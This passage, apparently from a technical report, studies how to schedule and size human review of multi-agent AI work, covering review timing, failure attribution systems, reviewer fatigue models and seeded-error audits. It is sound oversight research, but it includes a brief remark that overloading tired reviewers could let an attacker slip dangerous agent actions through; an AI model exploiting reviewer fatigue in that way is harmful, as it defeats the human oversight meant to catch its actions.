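Reviews raised the scores of the related-work sections by about one point, but their timing made no clear difference to quality. The schedule with growing gaps (1, 4, 9) scored 5.06 and the nearly even one (2, 5, 8) scored 5.01, a difference well within the margin of error. Three late reviews did as well as either, but they required 60 percent more reading than the schedule with growing gaps.

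Timing mattered more for the web pages, where schedules that bunched all three reviews together did worst. But the results don't show that growing gaps are better than even ones, because one schedule with growing gaps scored slightly higher than the nearly even schedule and the other scored lower. The nearly even schedule also satisfies the theorem, since its gaps of 2, 3 and 3 never shrink. Of the schedules tested, only the one with three late reviews doesn't satisfy it.

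The model reviewers had a detailed statement of what the "person" wanted, and they never got tired or changed their minds. People often work out what they want by seeing a draft. These experiments can't show whether that makes an early review less useful, because there is little to react to, or more useful, because it prevents a lot of work in the wrong direction.

### Why the recommendations differ

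The models give different answers mainly because they use different objectives and different ways of counting the cost of a review. The next table shows their results for the same problem, a chain of ten steps with three reviews.

| Aim | Cost of a review | Best reviews after steps |
|---|---|---|
| Least rework, with a correct final result (Zhao and colleagues) | The same each time | 3, 6, 10 |
| Learning which step fails (Emadi) | The same each time | 2, 5, 7 |
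| Fit to a person's intention (Luo and Ding) | Grows with the whole draft | 1, 3, 7 |
| Fit to a person's intention | Grows with the new steps only | 2, 5, 8 |

In the first row, the order of the three gaps doesn't matter, so reviews after steps 4, 7 and 10 are equally good. That schedule includes a review at the end because the result has to be correct, while Emadi's omits it because the outcome of the finished job serves as a final test. The last two rows use the revision factor and cost ratio from the earlier example, and the last row has ties.

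Three of the four schedules are close to even. The exception is the third, which places reviews earlier because the reviewer rereads the whole draft each time. A team can therefore start with even spacing and adjust it for whatever is unusual about its own chain. If a step is expensive or irreversible, the nearest review should move to just before it. If the agent is most likely to misunderstand the task at the beginning, perhaps because the person hasn't explained it well, the first review should come earlier. Jarred Sumner did something similar in the Bun port when he read the translation guide before the main work began.

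The three reviews can also differ in kind. A short look at the outline after step 1 can correct a misunderstanding, while a review at the end has to find errors of fact. Luo and Ding suggest always placing one review at the end in practice. In their model, with the same numbers as before, the other two then fall after step 1 or 2 and after step 4 or 5. A final review also fits *Sherlock*'s finding that faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first.

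### When a late review is best

A single review at the end makes sense when redoing the work costs little. In Zhao and colleagues' model, for a ten-step chain with a 5 percent error rate per step, one review at the end is cheaper than two evenly spaced ones if a review costs more than about four steps of agent work. With a 1 percent error rate, that threshold falls to about half a step. An hour of an expert's time can easily cost more than an agent's entire run, so for many short jobs it is cheapest to let the agent finish and rerun it if the result is bad. This changes if a deadline leaves little time for reruns, or if the chain is so long that a complete run is seldom free of errors. At a 5 percent error rate, a chain of 100 steps succeeds less than 1 percent of the time.

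Late reviews are also better when later steps repair early errors, or when the last steps are the most likely to go wrong. In Bu and colleagues' pipelines, agents that could see the original problem recovered from many faults by themselves, so an early review would have spent time on errors that the agents would have fixed anyway. Luo and Ding's theorem excludes the case where the last steps are the most error-prone, because it assumes that the agent drifts equally fast after every review.

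Some faults become visible only when the parts are combined. Emadi's examples are a component that no one can test until it is in place and a proof step that looks odd but is valid in context. A reviewer who sees either one early may approve a faulty part or reject sound work.

If a reviewer can only stop a bad result from going out, not correct it, a single review belongs at the end. At that point the reviewer can detect errors from any step, as long as they are still visible, including errors that an earlier review would have come too soon to catch.

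That condition often fails. Trippi notes that an assembly may be easy to test until its outer casing goes on, and impossible to test afterwards. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only a polished summary can't tell that an agent dropped half of the survey responses six steps earlier. If later steps will hide an error, the team has to review the work before those steps or keep the earlier output and check it at the end.

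## What can be borrowed from software testing?

Software testing has a rule for what to recheck after a change, and the rule applies to human review almost unaltered. Testing also has methods for ordering checks and tracing failures, but these need more adjustment. Programmers keep a *test suite*, a set of small programs that each run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. They run it after changes to catch *regressions*, faults in things that used to work. A large suite can take hours, so programmers have long had to decide which tests to run first and which to skip.

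### Ordering tests so that faults show early

*Test-case prioritisation* means ordering tests to expose faults as early as possible. Gregg Rothermel, Sebastian Elbaum and their colleagues, who began studying it around 2000, scored an order by its *average percentage of faults detected*, or APFD. For n tests and m faults,

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ) / (n · m) + 1/(2n),

where Tᵢ is the position of the first test that exposes fault i. The score is the share of faults found so far, averaged over the whole run. With five tests, it is 0.9 if the first test exposes every fault and 0.1 if only the last one exposes any.

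Suppose a program has ten functions and five faults, and the suite has these five tests.

| Test | Functions it runs | Faults it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 1 |
| B | 1 to 5 | 2 |
| C | 2 to 5 | none |
| D | 7 to 9 | 3 and 4 |
| E | 9 and 10 | 5 |

The team doesn't know the faults in advance, but it can record which functions each test runs. *Greatest coverage first* sorts the tests by how many functions they run, which gives the order A, B, C, D, E. The five faults are first detected at positions 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, so the APFD is 1 − 16/25 + 1/10 = 0.46.

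*Greatest additional coverage first* is the greedy algorithm again: it picks whichever test runs the most functions that no earlier test has run. After A, tests B and C would add nothing, so the order becomes A, D, E, B, C. The faults then appear at positions 1, 4, 2, 2 and 3, and the APFD is 0.62. The best possible order starts with D and has an APFD of 0.66.

In the early experiments, all the ordering rules exposed faults sooner than an unsorted suite did, though the best possible order would have done much better. Additional coverage didn't consistently beat total coverage. The example shows one weakness of the additional rule. Test A runs the function with fault 2 but doesn't trigger the fault, and the rule then postpones test B because A has already covered everything B covers. In later experiments on Java programs, a compromise could beat both rules by treating a function as only partly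 checked after one test, so that a second test of the same function still got some credit.

Reviews need the same compromise because reviewers can miss errors. If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, whatever a review covers should keep 20 percent of its weight when the team picks the next output to review. The "functions" could be the agents, sources and methods behind each output. Suppose four agents wrote 40 analyses from five datasets. The ten longest analyses might all come from one agent, but five well-chosen ones could cover every agent and dataset.

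APFD itself is less useful for reviews. Programmers usually run the whole test suite eventually, so the order only affects how soon they find the faults. A reviewer who runs out of time never reads the remaining outputs, so a better score is the share of errors found in the time available for review. In the example, the first order exposes two faults in the first three tests, and the second exposes four. APFD also treats all faults as equally serious and all tests as equally long, although Elbaum and colleagues later proposed a version that weights both. A team can score an order only if it knows where the errors were, so it has to try the rule on old jobs or planted errors.

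### When an old approval lapses

After changing a program, programmers often run only some of its tests, a practice called *regression test selection*. A *safe* method keeps every test whose result the change could alter. A *minimising* method keeps just enough tests to run each changed part at least once, which is faster but can miss a regression. Both need *change impact analysis*, which follows dependencies from the change to everything it could affect.

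In a task graph, the affected outputs are the changed output and its dependents. If someone corrects dataset D in the five-output example, the three analyses need checking again, but an approval of plan P still stands. A correction to A1 leaves all the other approvals in place.

A reviewer approves an output as right given its inputs at the time, so a team has to record which versions the reviewer saw. Jarmak ties an automated verdict to the exact versions of the output and the verifier, and to the environment in which the check ran. An output that fails comes back as a new version with a new identity, so nobody can quietly edit something that already has a verdict. For a human approval, the record should also include the versions of the inputs and of the client's request, since the approval can lapse if either changes. It can also lapse when nobody changes the graph, for example if an agent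 copied a price from a website that has since updated it.

When an input changes, how much an earlier approval is still worth depends on how the agents regenerate the output. Suppose an analysis had a 20 percent chance of error, and a reviewer with a 90 percent catch rate lowered this to 2 percent. If the dataset then changes and a program reruns the approved script on the new data, the script is still almost certainly sound. If an agent instead writes a new analysis from scratch, the chance of error returns to 20 percent and the old approval is worthless. New data can also overturn the conclusions without affecting the script, so it helps to approve the two separately.

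If a build tool, which turns source code into a working program, rebuilds a file and gets an identical result, it doesn't need to rebuild anything that uses that file. In the same way, if a revised plan leads to exactly the same dataset, the analyses keep their approvals. But a language model rarely writes the same text twice, so comparing whole files would void nearly every approval downstream of a rerun. It is better to compare the values that later agents use.

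*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that would make this easier. Its planning agent names every value that one agent passes to another, so a record could show which values the agent behind each output received. If an analysis received only three of a dataset's 40 columns, a correction to any other column wouldn't affect its approval. The record has to cover everything the agent read, not just what appears in its output. An agent might have rejected a column because it had too many gaps, and filling them could change that decision.

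VeriMAP doesn't use the names to avoid repeating work. When a subtask keeps failing its checks, the system revises the plan and starts again from the beginning. That is acceptable when only agents repeat work, but it would void every human approval in the graph. Selective re-checking is unsafe if the graph is incomplete, because a missing edge, like those behind the invented contact list in the AI Village, leaves an outdated approval in place.

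Lapsed approvals also affect the order of reviews. If a team reviews A1 before D, there is a 10 percent chance that D needs a correction. The agent would then rewrite A1, and someone would have to review it again. A team that is sure to review both should therefore start with D. If it might run out of time after one review, it should start with the more valuable one, which for the combined report is A1.

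### Predicting faults from a dependency graph

A program's dependency graph may also help predict where the faults are, even though the number of dependents turned out to be a poor guide to how much damage they would do. In *Predicting Defects using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs*, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2008) studied the compiled files of Windows Server 2003. They measured each file's place in the graph by, for example, its number of dependencies and its betweenness. Models built from these measures had a *recall* (the share of faulty files identified) 10 percentage points higher than models built from code complexity. The network measures also identified 60 percent of the files that Windows developers considered critical, twice as many as the complexity measures.

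Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Putting it All Together*, added information on which developers had worked on which parts. On Windows Vista and six releases of the programming tool Eclipse, the combined network predicted failures at least as well as earlier methods in every case, with recall of up to 85 percent.

Premraj and Herzig (2011) replicated the study on three Java projects, including Eclipse, in *Network versus Code Metrics to Predict Defects*, with less encouraging results. They first trained models on a random two-thirds of the files in a release and tested them on the rest, much as Zimmermann and Nagappan had. Network measures raised accuracy by 20 to 25 percent, more than in the original study. Then they trained the models on one release and tested them on the next, which is how a company would have to use them. The advantage disappeared, and eight simple measures of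 the code did as well as about 58 network measures. There was also almost no difference when they trained on one project and tested on another.

Random splits probably overstate how well the network measures predict faults. A single fault often involves several linked files, so a model can be trained on some of them and tested on the others. A team that wants to predict errors in agent outputs should therefore train on earlier jobs and test on later ones.

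Later work hasn't settled the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Impact of Dependency Network Metrics on Software Defect Prediction*, Gong, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2022) found eight earlier comparisons with conflicting conclusions and ran their own on 30 versions of nine projects. They tested three tasks: predicting whether a file is faulty, predicting how many faults it has, and ranking faulty files by the effort needed to deal with them. They tried each task in three settings: within one version, on later versions, and on other projects. Network measures, alone or with code measures, helped in five of the nine combinations of task and setting, sometimes only slightly.

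Within a single version, the network measures helped with all three tasks. On later versions and other projects, they helped only with the ranking that accounts for effort. Of the three tasks, that ranking is the most like choosing what to review, so the graph may be of some use to reviewers even if it can't predict how many errors an output contains.

Heavy use can itself raise a software file's recorded fault count, though, which weakens the analogy with task graphs. People edit a heavily used file for years, and each edit can add a fault. Its many users are also more likely to notice and report faults. An agent's output normally exists before anything uses it, so its fan-out can't have caused its errors, but its fan-in could have, because an agent with many inputs has more to reconcile. Fan-in is therefore the more sensible place to start when predicting error rates from the graph.

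### Searching for the source of a known failure

When a deliverable turns out to be wrong, a reviewer can trace the error by repeatedly halving the chain of steps that produced it. The reviewer checks the middle output. If it is wrong, the error came from that step or an earlier one, and if it is right, the error came from a later step. The reviewer then repeats this on the remaining half. A chain of n steps takes about log₂ n reviews, so a thousand steps take about ten. Programmers use the same method to find which of many changes broke a program.

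Halving relies on the reviewer judging each output correctly. If the error starts in the first of 16 steps, the reviewer has to recognise a wrong output four times in a row. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of wrong outputs will manage this only 66 percent of the time. A miss sends the search into the wrong half, and it ends at a step that didn't introduce the error. To catch this, the reviewer can compare that step's output with its input. If the input was already wrong, the error started earlier.

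The method also assumes that every output after the source is wrong. When later steps repair errors, the search can find a mistake that did no harm. Suppose an agent makes an error at step 3, repairs it at step 5, and makes another at step 7 that ruins the result at step 8. The reviewer checks step 4, which is wrong, then step 2, which is right, then step 3, which is wrong. The search therefore identifies step 3 as the source, but correcting that step would not fix the result.

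This is likely to happen often. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), people marked 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or between seven and eight per run. Only one error in each run was decisive. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62 percent, and 7 percent had no effect because nothing used them. The rest lasted until the end of the run.

A reviewer can avoid most repaired errors by working backwards from the failure, checking each output until one is right. The final series of wrong outputs began at the step immediately after that one. This takes six reviews when the source is five steps back, which was the median distance in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Repeatedly halving the run takes about as many reviews when it has 50 steps.

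Branches also make the search harder, because finding one output correct reveals little about parallel branches. It clears only that output and the outputs it depends on, at least for errors that would have shown. The best output to check is one that depends on about half of the suspects, but there may not be one. If a report draws directly on 15 independent datasets, there are 16 suspects and the search can take 15 reviews, compared with four in a chain of 16 outputs.

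Programmers can sometimes find a fault by replacing half of a program's parts with those from the last version that worked. If the fault disappears, it was in the half they replaced, and they can repeat the process on that half. Agents could rerun a report in the same way without using any human time. But when agents do a job for the first time, there is no earlier working version to take parts from.

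Branches can also speed up a search, because sibling outputs share the same ancestors. In the five-output example, if the team knows only that A1 is wrong, there is a 46 percent chance that the error came from the plan or the dataset. If A2 is right, the error must be in A1 itself, since any upstream error would have made both wrong. If A2 is also wrong, the chance of an upstream error rises to 81 percent. If all three analyses are wrong, it is about 95 percent.

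### Systems that look for the decisive step

Several systems from 2026 try to automate this search. Most use *Who&When*, a benchmark of failed runs in which people marked the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best models found the exact step only 14.2 percent of the time.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model write down how the task should go. The model doesn't see the agents' intermediate steps, so their reasoning can't mislead it. *FALAT* then marks suspicious steps and labels whether the later step in each pair builds on the earlier one, ignores it, corrects it or introduces a new error. It discards steps whose effects were corrected or never used, then assesses whether fixing each of the three strongest candidates would have produced the right answer.

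TrajDebug, a system by Qi and colleagues, counts something as an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and the instruction or result it contradicts. It then looks for evidence that a later step withdrew the statement. It keeps a repaired error as a candidate if the repair used more than half of the run, because the agent may have had too little time left to finish.

The table shows how often each method identified the exact step on Who&When. An algorithm designed the agent teams in one part of the benchmark, and people designed them in the other.

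| Method | Teams designed by an algorithm (126 runs, 9 steps on average) | Teams designed by people (58 runs, 52 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Claude Opus 4.6 directly | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| FALAT, best results | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| TrajDebug | 48.4% | 22.4% |

These differences are all small, and a single run in the smaller part changes the score by 1.7 percentage points. The comparison is also slightly unfair to FALAT, which got its best results with MiniMax 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, probably weaker models than Claude Opus 4.6. With those models, it beat an earlier system by 9 and 12 points. TrajDebug had a clearer lead on coding runs averaging 120 steps, where it found the exact step 24.4 percent of the time, compared with 17.4 percent for the best model asked directly.

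Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, have since improved on the best earlier results by about 3 to 4 points. Their system also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress, and for the step that started or sustained the loop. Tracing dependencies can miss such a loop because the run may fail without any wrong result passing from one step to the next.

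At this accuracy, a suggestion saves reviewers little time when halving the run reliably finds the error. Halving a 52-step run takes about 5.7 reviews. Checking FALAT's suggestion first, and halving only if it is wrong, takes an average of 1 + 0.71 × 5.7 = 5.0 reviews. The systems should be more useful when repaired errors or parallel branches make halving unreliable.

Agents can also test whether a suspected step caused a failure by repairing it and rerunning the steps that follow, as Hou and colleagues did in *EDGE*. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for each step of a failed run. A model proposes three small corrections to the step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. CausalFlow found such a correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 percent).

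This is a repair rate, so it isn't comparable with the accuracies above. A correction can also succeed at a step that isn't the source of the error, because replacing a late step that states the wrong answer with one that states the right answer also saves the run. The system ran the corrected version only on the programming tasks, which account for 201 of the 555 repairs. On the others, a language model predicted the outcome. Bonagiri and colleagues also didn't compare the system with simply running the task again, which Huang and colleagues found can rescue many failed runs.

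When a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to the programming tasks, it repaired 80 percent of failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow, but it changed more of the text. Smaller repairs can still be better for a team that relies on human approvals, because fewer approvals lapse and reviewers have less to reread.

### Tests are cheap, repeatable and exact

Competent people can disagree about an output, whereas a test usually gives the same result each time. Qi and colleagues had three people look for the decisive step in each failed run of their benchmark. In 8 percent of the coding runs, no two chose the same step, even though they knew the run had failed and could read all of it.

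An approval should therefore reduce, but not eliminate, suspicion of an output. Suppose a reviewer with an 80 percent catch rate has approved both the plan and the dataset in the five-output example. The chance that either is wrong is then about 3 percent. But if all three analyses later turn out to be wrong, that chance rises to 80 percent, and the team should review the plan and the dataset again.

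The other big difference is human effort. Most of the effort in a test goes into writing it, and it can then run thousands of times, while a review takes about as much effort each time and covers only one version. Programmers commonly write a new test whenever they find a fault, so that the same fault can't return unnoticed. Reviewers can do the same. If a reviewer finds survey answers coded as 7 on a five-point scale, an agent can write a check that rejects any code above 5. The check then runs on every later dataset, and the reviewer can spend the time on something else.

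Writing checks for each subtask works best for errors that a program can recognise, as the results for VeriMAP suggest. Its planner writes these checks in Python where it can and in plain language otherwise. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a general verifier that saw only the subtask's instructions and context. On hard programming problems, VeriMAP used an average of 14 Python checks and two plain-language ones per problem, and its accuracy was 40.5 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for the general verifier. On questions that require several documents, nearly all the checks were in plain language, and the accuracies were 78.2 and 77.6 percent. With two other models as planners, VeriMAP scored 10 and 14 percentage points below the general verifier on these questions. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the form of the checks may not fully explain the results.

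Adding more plain-language checks doesn't necessarily help, because VeriMAP rejects a subtask's output if it fails any of them. If an output faces seven such checks and each independently rejects 5 percent of sound outputs, about 30 percent of sound outputs will fail at least one. Adding exact tests doesn't cause this problem, which is why a suite of a million assertions was practical for Bun.

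## How much review can people do well, and what waits while they do it?

A person can review only a limited number of outputs attentively. Beyond that limit, extra reviews lower the share of errors the person catches and can even lower the total caught. During a review, the agents either wait or build on work that the reviewer may reject. Experiments show that people miss many errors even when they aren't tired, but estimates of how quickly the share caught falls as agents send more work still rest largely on assumptions.

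### When more reviews find fewer errors

The earlier formulas use a constant catch rate. Suppose instead that doing n reviews in a day gives a catch rate of r(n) on each of them. Let vᵢ be the loss that review i would avert if the reviewer never missed an error. If these losses add up, the day's reviews avert

r(n) · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

One more review is then worthwhile only if

r(n+1) · vₙ₊₁ > [r(n) − r(n+1)] · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

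The left side is the loss the new review averts, and the right side is the extra loss from errors the reviewer now misses in the other outputs.

Extra reviews can do harm simply because they leave less time for each one. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours, needs 10 minutes to become familiar with each output, and then has about a 5 percent chance per minute of noticing an error. With t minutes left to look for errors, the catch rate is 1 − e^(−t/20).

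| Outputs reviewed in eight hours | Minutes left to look for errors in each | Catch rate | Errors found if each output has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 92% | 7.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 78% | 9.3 |
| 18 | 17 | 57% | 10.2 |
| 24 | 10 | 39% | 9.4 |
| 40 | 2 | 10% | 3.8 |

The best number of outputs to review is 18, even though the reviewer then misses more than 40 percent of the errors. Beyond 18, the reviewer finds fewer errors only because of the 10 minutes of familiarisation. If familiarisation took no time, skimming more outputs would always find more errors in this example.

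Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models tiredness instead of haste. An automated guard gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and *escalates* the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person for approval. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and counted 83 as dangerous to run without approval. After ℓ reviews, the person's catch rate is

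max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)],

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
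| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

All these failure rates are high partly because the guard is poor at judging such difficult actions. It would have to escalate nearly all the safe actions to ensure that no dangerous one ran without review.

Escalating everything does harm in this model only because of the order in which actions arrive. Even a tired reviewer catches 20 percent, so escalating an action always makes that action safer, but it leaves the reviewer more tired for later ones. If the whole batch could wait, and the reviewer somehow knew to read the 83 dangerous actions first, the same formula gives only about 37 percent of them getting through, fewer than at the best escalation rate. Five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, could take 25 actions each and miss nothing. When several outputs are waiting, a tiring reviewer should therefore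 start with the most valuable review.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to measurements of people. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers, so the figures illustrate a possible effect but can't tell a team how many approvals to allow. (If real reviewers do tire like this, an attacker could exploit it by overloading them.)

Which actions count as dangerous is also debatable. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among all three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because a model played every role, people may disagree more or less than this.

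### How many errors people miss

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half-hour. Rare targets are also easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewing agent outputs works the same way, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors as agents make fewer of them.

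In a study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published by the software company SmartBear in 2006, reviewers found fewer defects per line when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. Keeping up with the Bun port would have required reading about 6,000 lines an hour. The study didn't count the defects reviewers missed, so we can't use it to calculate the share they caught.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that supervising agents may wear down attention in several ways. Users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests report that they stop reading them closely. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to describe what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Much of this evidence comes from interviews, self-reports and older kinds of automation, so it makes a decline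 in the share of errors caught plausible but doesn't show how that decline progresses. Turan proposes a study to measure how the share changes for agent approvals, and knows of no earlier one.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people check finished agent work. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had completed office tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles. Each person saw the instructions, a replay of the run and the results. In half of the sessions, they could also open a graph of the agent's steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

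Every run contained an error, so a correct judgement meant catching it. People did so in 65 percent of sessions with the graph (15 of 23) and 30 percent without it (7 of 23). Most of the difference came from errors that were visible in the graph's structure. In one task, the instructions swapped two groups of articles, so each went to the wrong place. Five of six people noticed this with the graph and one of six without it. The graph helped less when the agent had mistaken a fictional place for a European one, because noticing that required knowledge of the place rather than the steps.

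The way people checked made an even larger difference.

| What participants did | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the final output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the graph of steps | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at the output and the graph separately | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources with each other | 17 of 23 |

*Comparing sources* included checking the output against the instructions, or rerunning a step and comparing its result with the final output. Participants who looked only at the output often checked that it existed but not whether it was right. One saw three applications in a folder and three rows in the results, and assumed the job had worked.

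These groups are small, and participants chose how to check, so the more careful people may have been better at the task anyway. The comparison between participants with and without the graph is stronger evidence because Wu and colleagues assigned who got it. The study can't show how often people reject sound work, and someone who called every run a failure would have scored 100 percent. Unlike the perfect reviewer in Turan's model, participants missed more than half of the errors overall. Tiredness probably doesn't explain this, because nobody reviewed more than three runs.

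For a task graph, this suggests showing the reviewer each output together with its instructions and the outputs it uses. Bu and colleagues similarly found that an inspector agent was useful only when it could see the original problem. An output with a high fan-in takes longer to review properly because the reviewer has more inputs to compare it with.

### How reviewer quality changes the amount of review

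When reviewers miss more errors, a team may need more review to reach the same standard. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate how much more for 16 AI systems that audit medical records. For each case, a system answers a question, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and states its confidence. The hospital accepts answers above a confidence threshold and defers the rest to a clinician. The share of cases that end up right is

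R = c · a + (1 − c) · h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

No clinicians took part in the experiment, so h is an assumption. It differs from the catch rate because some of the reviewed answers were already right. If 40 percent of them are wrong and clinicians never change a right answer to a wrong one, h = 0.90 requires a catch rate of 75 percent, and h = 0.80 requires 50 percent.

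Chatrath and colleagues chose a confidence threshold for each system on half of the 750 cases and tested it on the other half. They repeated this for 31 reliability targets and five values of h.

| Reviewed cases assumed to end up right | Average share of cases sent to review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 38.9% |

Lowering h from 90 to 80 percent adds 23 percentage points to the review burden. With h at 80 percent, every case goes to a clinician in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target. Reviewer quality can also limit R. With h at 90 percent, the answers accepted without review were always less reliable than the reviewed ones, so no threshold could raise R above 90 percent.

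For a target of 76 percent, lowering h from 90 to 80 percent raises the share of cases that need review from 39.2 to 68.8 percent for GPT-5.4 but leaves it at 22.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.

Chatrath and colleagues keep h fixed however many cases the clinicians receive. If review quality falls as load rises, lower quality and higher load can reinforce each other. A team that expects h to be 90 percent would plan to send 53 percent of cases to review, on average. If that load lowers h to 85 percent, the team needs to send 65 percent, which may lower h again. The load might settle at a higher level or keep rising until people are reviewing everything badly. Adding reviewers or accepting a lower target breaks the cycle.

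A team can also run the calculation in reverse to find the worst reviewers it could accept. To meet the 76 percent target, the threshold chosen for GPT-5.5 needs an h of only 66 percent, while the one chosen for GPT-5.6-Luna needs 89 percent. A team using the GPT-5.6-Luna threshold therefore has to know how good its reviewers are.

### Measuring catch rates with seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that a team puts into an output to see whether reviewers find it. For example, someone might take a correct dataset, swap two columns and place the altered copy in the review queue. If reviewers find 16 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent. If they also find 24 real errors, the work probably contained about 30 (24/0.8), so they missed about six.

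The altered copy should go only to the reviewer, while the agents continue with the original. Otherwise, a seeded error that the reviewer misses would spread like a real one.

With only 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. Finding out whether load matters takes many more. To distinguish reliably between a catch rate of 80 percent in the morning and 60 percent in the afternoon, a team needs about 80 seeded errors in each period. Most teams would have to collect these over months or pool results from several reviewers.

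The estimate also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. Copies of real mistakes from earlier jobs are more realistic than invented ones, but they leave out any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more attentive. Airport security uses this effect by adding images of fictitious weapons to scans of real bags. If a team seeds errors for one week and then stops, the catch rate it measured may no longer apply.

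Reid and colleagues describe another method, in which experts examine a sample of past outputs without time pressure and decide which were wrong. The team then compares their verdicts with what reviewers caught under the normal workload. The comparison shows how much reviewers miss in practice, including kinds of error that nobody would have thought to seed.

Two people can also review the same outputs independently, and the overlap in what they find can be used to estimate the total number of errors. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other 18, with 15 in common. The first reviewer caught 15 of the second's 18, or 83 percent, which suggests a total of 20 × 18/15 = 24 errors. This estimate is usually too low, because both people tend to overlook the same difficult errors.

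Once a team has these measurements, it can set a limit on each reviewer's load. Reid and colleagues recommend separate limits for different levels of risk. They also suggest tracking the time spent on each approval, how long items have been in the queue and how often reviewers overrule the agents. If the load exceeds the limit, the team should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

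Catch rates may also decline over months as reviewers lose practice. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, which maintains their skills but uses some of the time agents were supposed to save.

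### Delay and the longest path

A checkpoint uses the reviewer's time and may also delay the job. The delay depends on the longest path through the task graph, since the job can't finish before that path does. In the five-output example, suppose the plan P takes 10 minutes, the dataset D takes 60, the analyses A1 and A2 take 20 each, and A3 takes 50. The client receives all the analyses together. The longest path runs through P, D and A3, so the job takes 120 minutes.

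A1 is ready after 90 minutes, so it has 30 minutes of *slack*, the time by which it could be late without delaying the job. If a reviewer approves A1 within 30 minutes, the checkpoint causes no delay. D has no slack, so a 30-minute wait for its approval makes the whole job 30 minutes later. The cost of a single checkpoint at output v is therefore

c(v) + g · max(0, wait − slack),

where c(v) is the cost of the review itself, g is the cost of each minute of delay, and the wait runs from the completion of the output to the verdict.

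Most of the wait may be time in the queue. If outputs reach one reviewer at random times and the lengths of the reviews vary a lot, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time before a review starts:

average review time · u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With 20-minute reviews, an output waits 20 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half of the time, 80 minutes at 80 percent, three hours at 90 percent and more than six hours at 95 percent. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the waits would be half as long. Agents that finish many outputs at once make them longer.

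Keeping reviewers fully occupied therefore delays the agents that have to wait for them. A team that treats its review budget only as a number of hours to use up will overlook this delay. Some idle time keeps the queue short, and it may also help prevent tired or hurried reviews.

### Running ahead and rolling back

Agents can sometimes *run ahead* of a checkpoint by using an output before its review is finished. If the reviewer rejects the output, the system *rolls back* by discarding everything built on it and rerunning those steps from the corrected version.

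Ro and colleagues built this into *Sherlock* because checks often change nothing. In their tests, most verifiers left more than 60 percent of outputs unchanged on tasks involving code, mathematics or following instructions. If m is the probability that the check leaves the output unchanged, the expected waste is

(1 − m) · (the cost of the work and checks done on its dependents in the meantime).

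A user can limit this waste with a budget. *Sherlock* runs ahead only with steps that should finish before the verifier does. Running ahead is a bad choice when m is low. With some verifiers on tool-use tasks, m was only 0.10 to 0.13, so the system would have discarded nearly all the work it did ahead.

The next table shows how much time running ahead saved on average, compared with waiting for each check.

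| Tasks | Reduction in time until every step has run | Reduction in time until the final answer has passed its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (CoTCollection) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
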